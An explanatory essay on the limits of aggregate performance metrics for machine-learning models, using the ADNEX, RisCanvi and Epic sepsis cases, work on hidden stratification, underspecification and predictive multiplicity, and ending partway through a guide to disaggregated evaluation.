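# Why aggregate performance metrics cannot explain a deployed model: global and local interpretation and the questions they leave open

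## What does a performance metric measure, and what would count as explaining a model?

In machine learning, a predictive model is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a number. The number usually estimates how likely it is that, for example, a borrower will default, a medical scan shows a tumour or an email is spam. A learning algorithm builds the function from past cases with known outcomes. Before using the model, an organisation normally tests it on further cases with known outcomes and reports a performance metric, such as accuracy, which summarises how well the outputs agreed with those outcomes. An explanation of a model describes, in terms a person can follow, how its outputs depend on its inputs. Demand for explanations has grown because many of the most accurate models are too complicated for anyone to read directly, and because hospitals, lenders and courts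 now use such models in decisions about individual people.

### Reading a confusion matrix

A case is described by x, a set of input variables or features such as age or income, and the model f gives it a score f(x) between 0 and 1. To turn scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold, so that cases at or above it get one decision and cases below it get the other.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through a medical example. ADNEX is a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. Researchers built it on data from 5,909 patients and later tested it on 894 others, of whom 434 turned out to have a malignant tumour. At a commonly recommended threshold of 10 percent, a woman at or above the line counts as high risk and becomes a candidate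 for more extensive surgery. A table that crosses the model's decisions with the true outcomes goes by the name of a confusion matrix:

| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Low risk | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Accuracy is the share of cases that the model put on the correct side of the threshold, (414 + 296) out of 894, or 79 percent. Sensitivity (or recall) is the share of malignant tumours that it flagged, 414 out of 434, or 95 percent. Specificity is the share of benign tumours that it left unflagged, 296 out of 460, or 64 percent. Positive predictive value (or precision) is the share of flagged women who had a malignant tumour, 414 out of 578, or 72 percent. A woman who has received a high-risk result will care most about the positive predictive value, since sensitivity is calculated only from tumours known to be malignant,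 and hers has not yet been diagnosed.

These numbers describe the model and the mix of patients together. Sensitivity uses only the malignant cases and specificity only the benign ones, so neither changes if only the ratio of malignant to benign cases changes, as *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) points out. Accuracy and positive predictive value do change. Suppose ADNEX keeps its sensitivity and specificity in a clinic where 5 percent of tumours are malignant. Its accuracy drops to about 66 percent and its positive predictive value to about 12 percent, though f is the same function as before. A rule that classified every woman as low risk would be 95 percent accurate there but would miss every cancer.

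AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. If every woman with a malignant tumour is paired with every woman with a benign one, AUC is the share of pairs in which the woman with the malignant tumour has the higher score. The ADNEX test had 199,640 such pairs, and the AUC was 0.91. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every ADNEX score by 100 would leave it at 0.91, even though no woman would then reach the 10 percent threshold.

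Calibration is the agreement between a model's scores and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 10 percent risk, about 10 percent have the condition. ADNEX did less well on calibration, because the test group contained 23 percent more malignant tumours than its scores implied. A model with a good AUC can still be poorly calibrated. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk scores in heart surgery, reports that studies of machine-learning models omit calibration more often than any other performance measure. Calibration alone is also weak evidence. A model that gave all 894 women a score of 49 percent, the overall rate of malignancy, would match the observed frequency but could not distinguish women with malignant tumours from the rest.

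Whether a metric improves can depend on what it leaves out. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's scores to match observed frequencies better, its accuracy at the 10 percent threshold got markedly worse. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equal errors, whereas a 10 percent threshold implies that the benefit of treating a malignant tumour is nine times the harm of an unnecessary operation. They prefer net benefit, which includes that weighting by subtracting one ninth of the proportion of false positives from the proportion of true positives. ADNEX's net benefit is 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving everyone extensive surgery.

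Even net benefit is calculated from only two columns of data, the outputs and the true outcomes. Accuracy is the average, over all cases, of a term that equals 1 when the decision matches the outcome and 0 otherwise. Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value average the same kind of term over part of the cases, AUC averages over pairs of cases, and calibration compares an average score with an average outcome. None of these formulas refers to how f arrived at its scores. If ADNEX were replaced by a printed list of the 894 women and their scores, every metric would keep its value. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton concludes that when people want an interpretation as well as the metrics, they must have some aim that predictions and labels do not capture. His example is an image classifier trained on pictures in which the only orange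 objects are basketballs. It may learn to call anything orange a basketball, and it will still score well on held-out pictures of the same kind.

### Four questions about one model

It helps to separate four things that a person might want to know.

| Question | Kind of answer | What the answer relates |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the model right? | Aggregate metric | Outputs and true outcomes, over the whole test set |
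| For whom is it right? | Disaggregated evaluation | Outputs and true outcomes, within each subgroup |
| What do its outputs depend on in general? | Global explanation | Outputs and features, over all relevant inputs |
| Why this output for this person? | Local explanation | Outputs and features, around one input |

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a metric separately for each subgroup, which is any set of cases that share a property, such as an age band or a hospital. Van Calster and colleagues did this for ADNEX when they drew calibration plots by menopausal status. Such plots can show that the scores are too low for one group of women, but not which measurements lower them.

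The division follows what users ask. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, compiled a bank of questions about AI systems and discussed it with 20 designers who worked on AI products at IBM. One category covers performance. Another covers "how" questions about the model's overall logic, which they match to global methods, while "why" questions about a single prediction call for local ones. Other categories include "why not" and "what would have to change for a different result". They have no separate category for "for whom", but Lipton gives a reason for one. He says that a person about to hand over control should care which examples a model gets right, as well as how often it is right. Handing over control loses little if the model's errors fall on cases that humans also get wrong, but supervision remains valuable if they fall on cases that humans get right.

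Everyday usage leaves "explanation" vague. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, takes it to be an answer to a why-question, which fits the loan applicant who asks why the bank refused. For models, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, give something more exact. They trained neural networks to predict which of two recipes a person would prefer, then searched for short sets of logical rules that reproduced the networks' choices. Let T be such a simple stand-in for f, and A a region of possible inputs. L(T, f, A) is the error that T makes in reproducing f on A, and Ω(T) measures how complex T is, for instance by counting its rules. T explains f on A if Ω(T) stays under a chosen limit and L(T, f, A) comes within a small tolerance of the lowest error that any candidate achieves. The two kinds of explanation differ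 only in the region:

- A global explanation is a T that explains f on the set of all inputs relevant to the task.
- A local explanation of f at an input x* is a T that explains f on the set of all inputs within a distance r of x*.

Unlike a metric, which compares f with true outcomes, an explanation in this sense compares T with f, so T may reproduce a bad model perfectly. The explanation of a given output can also change with the choice of r, the distance measure, and the complexity limit. Because T only has to come close to the best candidate, a poor approximation qualifies when all the candidates are poor, so an explanation of this kind means little until one knows the size of its error.

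Many methods that people call explanations do not build a stand-in for the model. Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* (2025) uses "global" and "local" more broadly. In Molnar's usage, global methods describe how features affect predictions on average, and local methods explain individual predictions. A global method applied to one part of the data gives a regional explanation.

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that metrics and explanations are both "statistics of functions", procedures that take a function f, a distribution of data and sometimes a particular input x, and return one or a few numbers. On this view, an explanation is a summary that loses information, just as accuracy is. They judge a summary by whether anyone can say which question it answers. Error rates meet this standard because a low expected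 error means that the model will probably label a new case from the same source correctly. In their view, many methods that assign importance to features do not meet it, because different methods give very different results for the same prediction and so cannot all be measuring the same thing.

### Why ask for an explanation at all?

The best-known argument comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. People need explanations, they say, when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete, meaning that it omits something people care about and cannot fully write down. They distinguish this from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can put a number on that uncertainty and reason with it. Incompleteness leaves a gap of unknown size, and they give five situations in which it arises:

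- A scientist wants knowledge from a model, and nobody has a complete formal account of what knowledge is.
- Engineers cannot list every scenario in which a complex system might fail, so they cannot test it from end to end.
- A lender wants to avoid discrimination, but its notion of fairness is too abstract to encode fully, and some biases may be ones that nobody thought of beforehand.
- The model optimises a substitute for the real goal, as when a clinical system aims at cholesterol control and ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment.
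- Two well-defined aims, such as privacy and prediction quality, pull against each other in ways that nobody fully understands.

In each case, an explanation can reveal the gap. If the system's reasoning is visible, a person can check it against the criterion no one managed to formalise.

This is a good argument for wanting explanations, but it does not show that any given method supplies them. Another possible response is to make the problem statement more complete. Lipton suggests that richer performance metrics could partly close the gap between what models optimise and what people want. Net benefit is a small example, because once clinicians state how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary operation, the metric can include that judgement. Failure scenarios and biases that nobody has thought of are harder to include, because there is nothing yet to put into a formula.

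Lipton objects mainly to the word "interpretability" itself. In the 2016 version of his paper, he says that researchers use it as if it were a technical term, even though it has no agreed meaning. People who ask for interpretability want different things: grounds for trust, hints about cause and effect that they can test, confidence that the model will keep working when conditions change, more information for a human decision-maker, or assurance that decisions are fair. A method that serves one of these aims may not serve the others.

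The properties said to make a model interpretable are just as varied. Lipton separates transparency, which is some understanding of how the model works, from post hoc explanation, which extracts information from a finished model without necessarily revealing its mechanism. Transparency can mean that a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure has known mathematical properties. A linear formula with thousands of terms may be harder to step through than a compact neural network, despite the common belief that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. Lipton advises anyone who calls a model interpretable to say in which sense.

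The complaint still holds ten years later. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some researchers distinguish interpretability from explainability while others use the words interchangeably. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) offers a mathematical definition, but notes that most work in the field is still informal and that some researchers expect no universal definition to emerge. Researchers can work without one by following the narrower rule in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which is to state what they are explaining, under which assumptions and with how much uncertainty.

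In public debate, people also demand that models be fair, accountable and transparent, and they often confuse these demands with explanation. Fairness means that a model does not discriminate against protected groups, and researchers often express it through criteria that compare error rates or decisions between groups. Accountability requires an identifiable person or organisation to answer for the model's decisions and correct mistakes. Transparency means that people can understand how the model works. It does not guarantee fairness, since a lender could publish every term of its scoring formula and still discriminate.

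### When a metric is enough

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a system does not need explanation if its errors have no significant consequences, or if people have studied and validated it so thoroughly in real use that they trust it despite its imperfections. Reading addresses on envelopes with software is a standard example of a well-studied task. The second exemption also covers high-stakes systems, since the paper's examples include aircraft collision avoidance.

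*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) argues that medical models should be thoroughly evaluated in any case, and that whether they also need explaining depends on their use. It is responding to the view, held by some writers on medicine, that a model that passes a rigorous trial needs no explanation, because doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody knows if trials show they work. The paper replies that a tool that predicts complications might need explaining if doctors have to weigh the reasons behind its prediction, though one that speeds up image reconstruction behind the scenes might not. That seems right as far as it goes, but it leaves open whether the explanations now available would improve anyone's care.

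A good score on a performance metric is weaker validation than a good result in a trial. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a model that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it had higher sensitivity than the human dispatchers and recognised cases faster. In a randomised trial with live calls, however, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than dispatchers working alone. Hildt thinks dispatchers may have hesitated because the model gave no reasons for its alerts, but no study has investigated this. The model also raised many false alarms.

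A metric can stay high while a model does harm. Doctors might withhold a treatment from patients for whom a model predicts a poor outcome, even though some of them would have benefited. Those patients then do badly, the prediction comes true, and both AUC and calibration may look excellent. An accurate account of how the scores depend on the patients' features would not reveal the harm either. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) therefore want evaluators to measure how a model affects treatment decisions and patients' outcomes.

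## What can a high overall score hide?

Even a score calculated correctly on suitable test cases doesn't show most of a model's behaviour. It is an average, so good results on common cases can outweigh bad results on rare ones. A training procedure can usually produce many models with the same score, and these may behave differently when conditions change or give different predictions for the same person.

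### One average, many patterns of error

Suppose a lender tests two models on the same 1,000 past applicants, of whom 900 belong to group A and 100 to group B.

| | Right in group A (of 900) | Right in group B (of 100) | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 855 (95%) | 60 (60%) | 915 (91.5%) |
| Model 2 | 828 (92%) | 87 (87%) | 915 (91.5%) |

The two models have the same overall accuracy, but Model 1 is three times as likely as Model 2 to make a wrong decision about an applicant from group B. Overall accuracy is 0.9a + 0.1b, where a is the accuracy on group A and b is the accuracy on group B, so a gain of one percentage point on A offsets a loss of nine on B. An overall accuracy of 91.5 percent is possible with any accuracy on group B from 15 to 100 percent.

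Group membership is only one way of dividing the applicants. A model with this score makes exactly 85 errors, and there are 1000!/(85! × 915!), or about 10^125, ways to choose which 85 of the 1,000 applicants it gets wrong. For yes-or-no decisions, each choice gives a different set of decisions with the same accuracy. These sets are not equally likely in practice, because models do not err at random, and a group that is small or hard to judge often gets more than its share of the errors. If errors did fall at random, group B would receive eight or nine of the 85 on average, and a model that put 40 of them there would be extraordinarily rare.

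A deployed model can have respectable accuracy and still fail at the task people care about. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, tested RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to inform decisions such as parole. Among 1,881 people released in 2019, its predictions of who would return to prison under a new sentence within five years were right 71.5 percent of the time. But only 29 percent returned, so predicting that nobody would return would have been right 71 percent of the time. RisCanvi missed 84 percent of those who returned. Singh and Castillo also tested an alternative that outside auditors had recommended, after training it on far more data. It missed only 12 percent of those who returned, but its accuracy was lower, at 64 percent, because it wrongly flagged 47 percent of the people who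 stayed out of prison, compared with 5 percent for RisCanvi. As with ADNEX, the choice between the two depends on how bad each kind of error is.

### Subgroups that nobody labelled

The lender can compare groups A and B only because it recorded each person's group. Medical images often lack such records. A label like "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different and carry different risks. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called such unrecognised subsets hidden stratification and tried three ways of measuring their effect.

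One way to find what a high score hides is to have an expert draw up a fuller list of subclasses and label the test images accordingly, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call schema completion. They did this for a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.994. The model found 98 percent of all 643 fractures, but only 90 percent of the subtle ones and 91 percent of those in a less common location. There were only 38 subtle fractures, so the 90 percent figure reflects about four misses. The gap was wider on MURA, a collection of limb X-rays labelled simply normal or abnormal. AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images that showed metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Poor labelling may explain part of the gap, since the original labels marked only 60 percent of the degenerative cases as abnormal. The researchers doubt that the gap matters much to patients, because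 degenerative disease is rarely urgent.

Another way is error auditing, in which an expert looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. A radiologist examined the errors of a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a chest drain, the usual treatment. In the test set, 80 percent of the collapsed lungs already had a drain. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The gap matters because an untreated collapsed lung can kill, and the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated.

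Experts' time is expensive, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried using an algorithm to group the test images by the model's internal representation, then compared error rates between groups. On the chest X-rays, drains appeared in 17 percent of the cases in a high-error group and 84 percent of those in a low-error group, which would have given a reviewer a strong hint that the model made more errors when there was no drain. On MURA, the groups did not help. Across the datasets, they reported performance differences of up to 20 percent on clinically important subsets.

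### When doing better at home means doing worse elsewhere

The chest drain is an example of a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps prediction in the training data but fails elsewhere because it is not tied to the thing predicted. A model's reliance on such a pattern should show up when the model moves to a new hospital. Researchers call data from the same source as the training data in-distribution, and data from a different source out-of-distribution. When they plot many models' accuracy on one kind of data against their accuracy on the other, the points usually lie close to a rising line, which they call "accuracy on the line". Many have taken this as a sign that spurious correlations do little harm in practice, because a model that relies on one should gain accuracy on in-distribution data and lose it on out-of-distribution data.

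Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the rising line can result from averaging over very different cases. Their method, OODSelect, searches the out-of-distribution data for a subset on which the line slopes downwards:

1. Train a large number of models on the in-distribution data, and measure each one's accuracy on held-out cases from the same source.
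2. Run every model on every out-of-distribution case, and record whether it was right.
3. Fix a subset size S. Any choice of S cases gives each model an accuracy on that subset, and so gives a correlation, across models, between home accuracy and subset accuracy.
4. Search for the S cases that make this correlation as low as possible.

There are far too many subsets to try them all. Salaudeen and colleagues instead give each case j a weight s_j between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights step by step to minimise

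corr(home accuracy, weighted accuracy elsewhere) + λ(S − Σ s_j)²

The second term keeps the total weight close to S. Before correlations are calculated, the accuracies are transformed with the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent. The search changes only which of the other cases count, so the models and their home accuracy stay the same.

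A correlation across a handful of models would be unreliable, so they trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, varying the architecture, the pretraining and the settings. They treat a correlation below −0.3 as a real reversal, and the table gives the largest subset whose correlation reached about that level.

| Dataset and task | Models trained | Out-of-distribution cases | Largest subset with a reversal |
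|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: any abnormality or none | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| CivilComments: toxic comments | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Camelyon, hospital 5: tumour in tissue slides | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| VLCS: objects in photographs | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Camelyon, hospital 4: tumour in tissue slides | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Terra Incognita: animals in camera-trap images | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
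| PACS: objects in different artistic styles | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

The chest X-ray result is the most striking. The models were trained on four collections of X-rays, and the out-of-distribution cases came from a fifth. The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 cases, but −0.60 on the selected 55,000, about three quarters of the total. At the other extreme, the correlation for PACS was 0.81 over the whole set, and only a selection of 6 to 8 percent of the cases showed a reversal.

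A strong positive correlation can hold even when most of the cases show the opposite trend, again because overall accuracy is an average. Suppose that one model does 1 percentage point worse than another on 77 percent of the cases and 10 points better on the remaining 23 percent. Its overall accuracy is then about 1.5 points higher. A correlation gives the direction of a trend and how consistent it is, but it doesn't measure how many more or fewer patients a hospital would classify correctly by picking the model with the better home score.

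Because the method searches tens of thousands of cases for a subset with a negative correlation, it might find one in pure noise. Salaudeen and colleagues guard against this mainly by selecting the subset using some of the models and calculating the reported correlation on the others. A subset that merely fitted the quirks of the first group would not give a negative correlation on the second. The reversal also held, though more weakly, when the two groups came from different families of architecture. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, so taking fewer cases does not by itself produce the reversal. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified cases had correlations near zero, which counts against the idea that the method simply collects hard or mislabelled images. Rank correlations, which a few extreme models cannot distort much, showed the same pattern.

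I would add the PACS result to this list, because there the same search found almost nothing.

These checks are good evidence against noise but weaker evidence about the cause. They split the models but not the cases, so the result concerns these particular 55,000 X-rays and gives no rule for recognising a similar new patient. In the subset, 39 percent of X-rays had no abnormal finding, compared with 38 percent overall, so it is not just a collection of healthy patients. One category of pleural abnormality, affecting the lining of the lungs, was somewhat more common in the subset (68 percent against 61), and the mix of sex and race also differed. Nobody has yet identified the misleading pattern in the images, if there is a single one.

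Press coverage made the finding sound stronger. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), an article from MIT's news office, quotes the co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". Those percentages match the sizes of the subsets in the table. But a correlation of −0.3 on such a subset means that models with better home scores tended to do somewhat worse there, not that the best model came last. Salaudeen and colleagues write in the final conference abstract that the rising line "can be" an artefact of aggregation, whereas they wrote "is often" in an earlier version.

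They also tested models trained on images and text together, without training them further on these datasets. For these models, accuracy on the selected subsets rose with home accuracy (correlations between 0.62 and 1.00). They do not take this as evidence of robustness, because the models' original training data may have included both sets of data or neither, so "home" has no clear meaning here.

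### Same score, different model

Averaging is more of a problem because the same training procedure can lead to different models, so testers cannot study one model's weaknesses once and for all. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source.

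When a training procedure is underspecified, retraining can produce a different fault each time, whereas a spurious correlation that every model learns from the data produces the same fault again. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict cancer in its data, so any model with the best possible test score would use them.

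Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person passes on the disease at a rate β and stays infectious for D days. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day and fit the early data equally well. But the model predicts that about 30 percent of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case, and less than 5 percent in the second. More careful fitting to the early data cannot determine which is right. That requires outside knowledge, such as how long patients stay infectious.

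To see whether this happens in large neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices in training, such as the network's starting weights. On the ordinary test images, they averaged 75.9 percent accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so anyone choosing by test score would have considered them interchangeable. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal particular weaknesses. On heavily pixelated copies of the test images, average accuracy was 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would do best on the pixelated ones.

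Pixelation lowered the scores of the 50 copies by about 56 points on average, and the seed shifted the result by only a few points either way. Underspecification explains why the copies differ under stress, but not most of the drop, which was common to all of them.

Comparing the copies' answers on individual images reveals more of their differences. Two of them gave different answers on 16 percent of ordinary test images and on 51 percent of the images in ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings. Copies of a larger classifier with more pretraining disagreed less, but still on 6 and 25 percent. The same happened with a medical model that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. The researchers trained ten versions, again differing only in the seed, and compared two closely. Those two had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera in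 the training data, but markedly different calibration on a fifth. A clinic with the fifth type of camera could not have known from the standard test which version it had bought.

Models with the same score may also rely on different things in the input. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained several models at once to answer questions about pictures, and penalised them for being sensitive to the same features. Three of the resulting models gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data while relying on different parts of the image. Because the penalty forced the models to differ, the experiment shows that such alternatives exist, but not how often ordinary training would find them. Their existence is enough to support the paper's main point, that if several ways of reading the pictures fit the data equally well, a score on that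 data cannot show which one will work elsewhere without some further assumption.

### Equally accurate models and the individual case

Equally accurate models can also disagree about ordinary cases from the same source as the training data. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and they call the collection of near-best models a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) defines the set as all models of a given type whose accuracy is within a tolerance ε of the best one. For a person x, it counts how many models in the set predict yes and how many predict no. The conflict ratio is the smaller count divided by the total. It is 0 if all the models agree about x and 0.5 if they split evenly, in which case the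 decision depends entirely on which model the organisation happened to choose.

Accuracy does put a ceiling on disagreement. Two yes-or-no models differ about a person only when exactly one of them is wrong, so the lender's two models, with 85 errors each, can disagree on at most 170 of the 1,000 applicants. They must disagree on at least 54, given how their errors divide between the groups. Singh and Castillo prove a general version. Let K models have an average error rate L, and write μ = KL, with δ for the fractional part of μ. The average share of cases on which two randomly chosen models agree is then at least

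1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

For 78 models with an error rate of 30 percent, this guarantees only about 57 percent agreement.

The amount of disagreement between similarly performing models varies widely in practice. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 models on five kinds of medical image, in batches of 50. Models within a batch differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. In the main experiments, all but two models were statistically indistinguishable from the best in their batch. The share of cases whose diagnosis depended on the choice of model ranged from 1.2 percent for one architecture on blood cell images to 50 percent for another on breast ultrasound.

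A case counts towards the 50 percent even if only one of the 50 models gives a different prediction from the rest. "Statistically indistinguishable" is also a weak condition when test data are scarce. The models in one breast ultrasound batch met it even though their accuracy varied by up to 16 percent. Some of those models may have been worse than others, but a hospital with only that test data could not have told which.

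Singh and Castillo found much less conflict when they built possible replacements for RisCanvi. They assembled 78 simple scoring formulas with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. The formulas gave quite different weights to the same facts about a prisoner, yet all 78 agreed on nearly 70 percent of the people in the test set, and two formulas picked at random agreed 91 percent of the time. The formulas disagreed mainly about people whose scores were close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements, which ruled out many alternatives, helped reduce disagreement. For example, every formula had to treat groups similarly and lower a prisoner's risk score for progress in rehabilitation.

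Even this low figure may understate the problem. Frohnapfel and colleagues created artificial data in which half the cases were coin tosses, which no model could predict. When they trained 10,000 decision trees on one fixed sample, the trees' predictions largely agreed, even on the coin tosses. Training on random resamples of the data revealed much more of the conflict, and 200 models were enough for a good approximation. The RisCanvi formulas all came from a single training set, as did each of Lockfisch's batches, so some of their agreement may be due to the particular people or images in the training data. However, Frohnapfel and colleagues included models up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best, a generous tolerance that leaves more room for conflict.

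Disagreement between equally accurate models may also affect some groups more than others. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier research in which predictions varied most near the decision threshold and the variation disproportionately affected people from minority groups. In the prison data, however, agreement between models stayed high within each subgroup. Where models do conflict, a lender cannot justify refusing a loan by citing its model's accuracy, because an equally accurate model would have approved it.

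### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that warns hospital staff about patients at risk. Epic had developed and validated it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

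Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own institution. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), they reported an AUC of 0.63, where guessing would score 0.5. According to a later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model caught 33 percent of sepsis cases, and only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

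Epic and the Michigan team had defined sepsis differently, one of the researchers said in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a statement from the university's health policy institute. Epic had not miscalculated, but it had relied on billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. A high AUC against billing codes shows that a model predicts those codes well, but the codes are only a proxy for the illness. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) points to another likely fault, the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a score that rises afterwards can look accurate without providing any warning.

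Later studies broadly supported the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three of them, covering 922,754 cases, and found an AUC of 0.65. That figure is an average over hospitals with very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that outside tests had produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

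Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. To compare the systems fairly, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
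| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

At every site, the new version beat the old one, whose AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But a hospital that copied its alert threshold from another could get far too many alerts or far too few. Epic also advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers had to exclude patients who developed sepsis in that time (last row of the table). At Michigan, the AUC of 0.82 therefore excludes almost a third of the patients with sepsis.

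The results also depend on what counts as one prediction. The AUCs in the table treat each hospital stay as a single case, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues treated every score as a separate prediction of sepsis at any later point in the stay, AUC fell to between 0.72 and 0.83. At Emory, it fell from 0.90 to 0.76.

According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the new model on its own patients. Their study was not designed to measure whether the model's alerts reduce deaths.

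## What does breaking results down by group reveal, and when does it mislead?

Wong and colleagues carried out a disaggregated evaluation of the Epic model when they reported its results separately for four health systems. This kind of breakdown can show which groups a model works badly for. It can also mislead, because two groups' results may differ for reasons that have little to do with the model's quality, such as chance, the choice of threshold or the mix of cases in each group.

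### Carrying out a disaggregated evaluation

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the groups, for example by age, sex, hospital or type of scanner. Evaluators should do this before they see any results, since otherwise they will tend to test whichever differences already look large.
2. Choose a metric that allows a fair comparison. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a statistical toolbox for medical imaging, warn that precision changes with a group's base rate, the share of its members who have the condition. The usual measure of calibration error changes with the number of cases.
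3. Fix the threshold, if the metric needs one, normally at the value the deployed model uses.
4. Calculate the metric in each group.
5. Attach a confidence interval, a range that allows for the luck of the sample. If evaluators drew many samples and calculated a 95 percent interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true value.
6. Test whether the differences between groups are larger than chance would produce, and allow for the number of tests.

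Some of these choices affect the conclusion, so *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) urges evaluators to document them and their reasons.

For metrics that are simple proportions, such as accuracy and sensitivity, Sutariya and Petersen use the Wilson interval. If the model is right on a proportion p of n cases, and z = 1.96, the 95 percent interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

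The table applies it to four groups in which the model was right 90 percent of the time.

| Right | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 450 of 500 | 87% to 92% |
| 4,500 of 5,000 | 89% to 91% |

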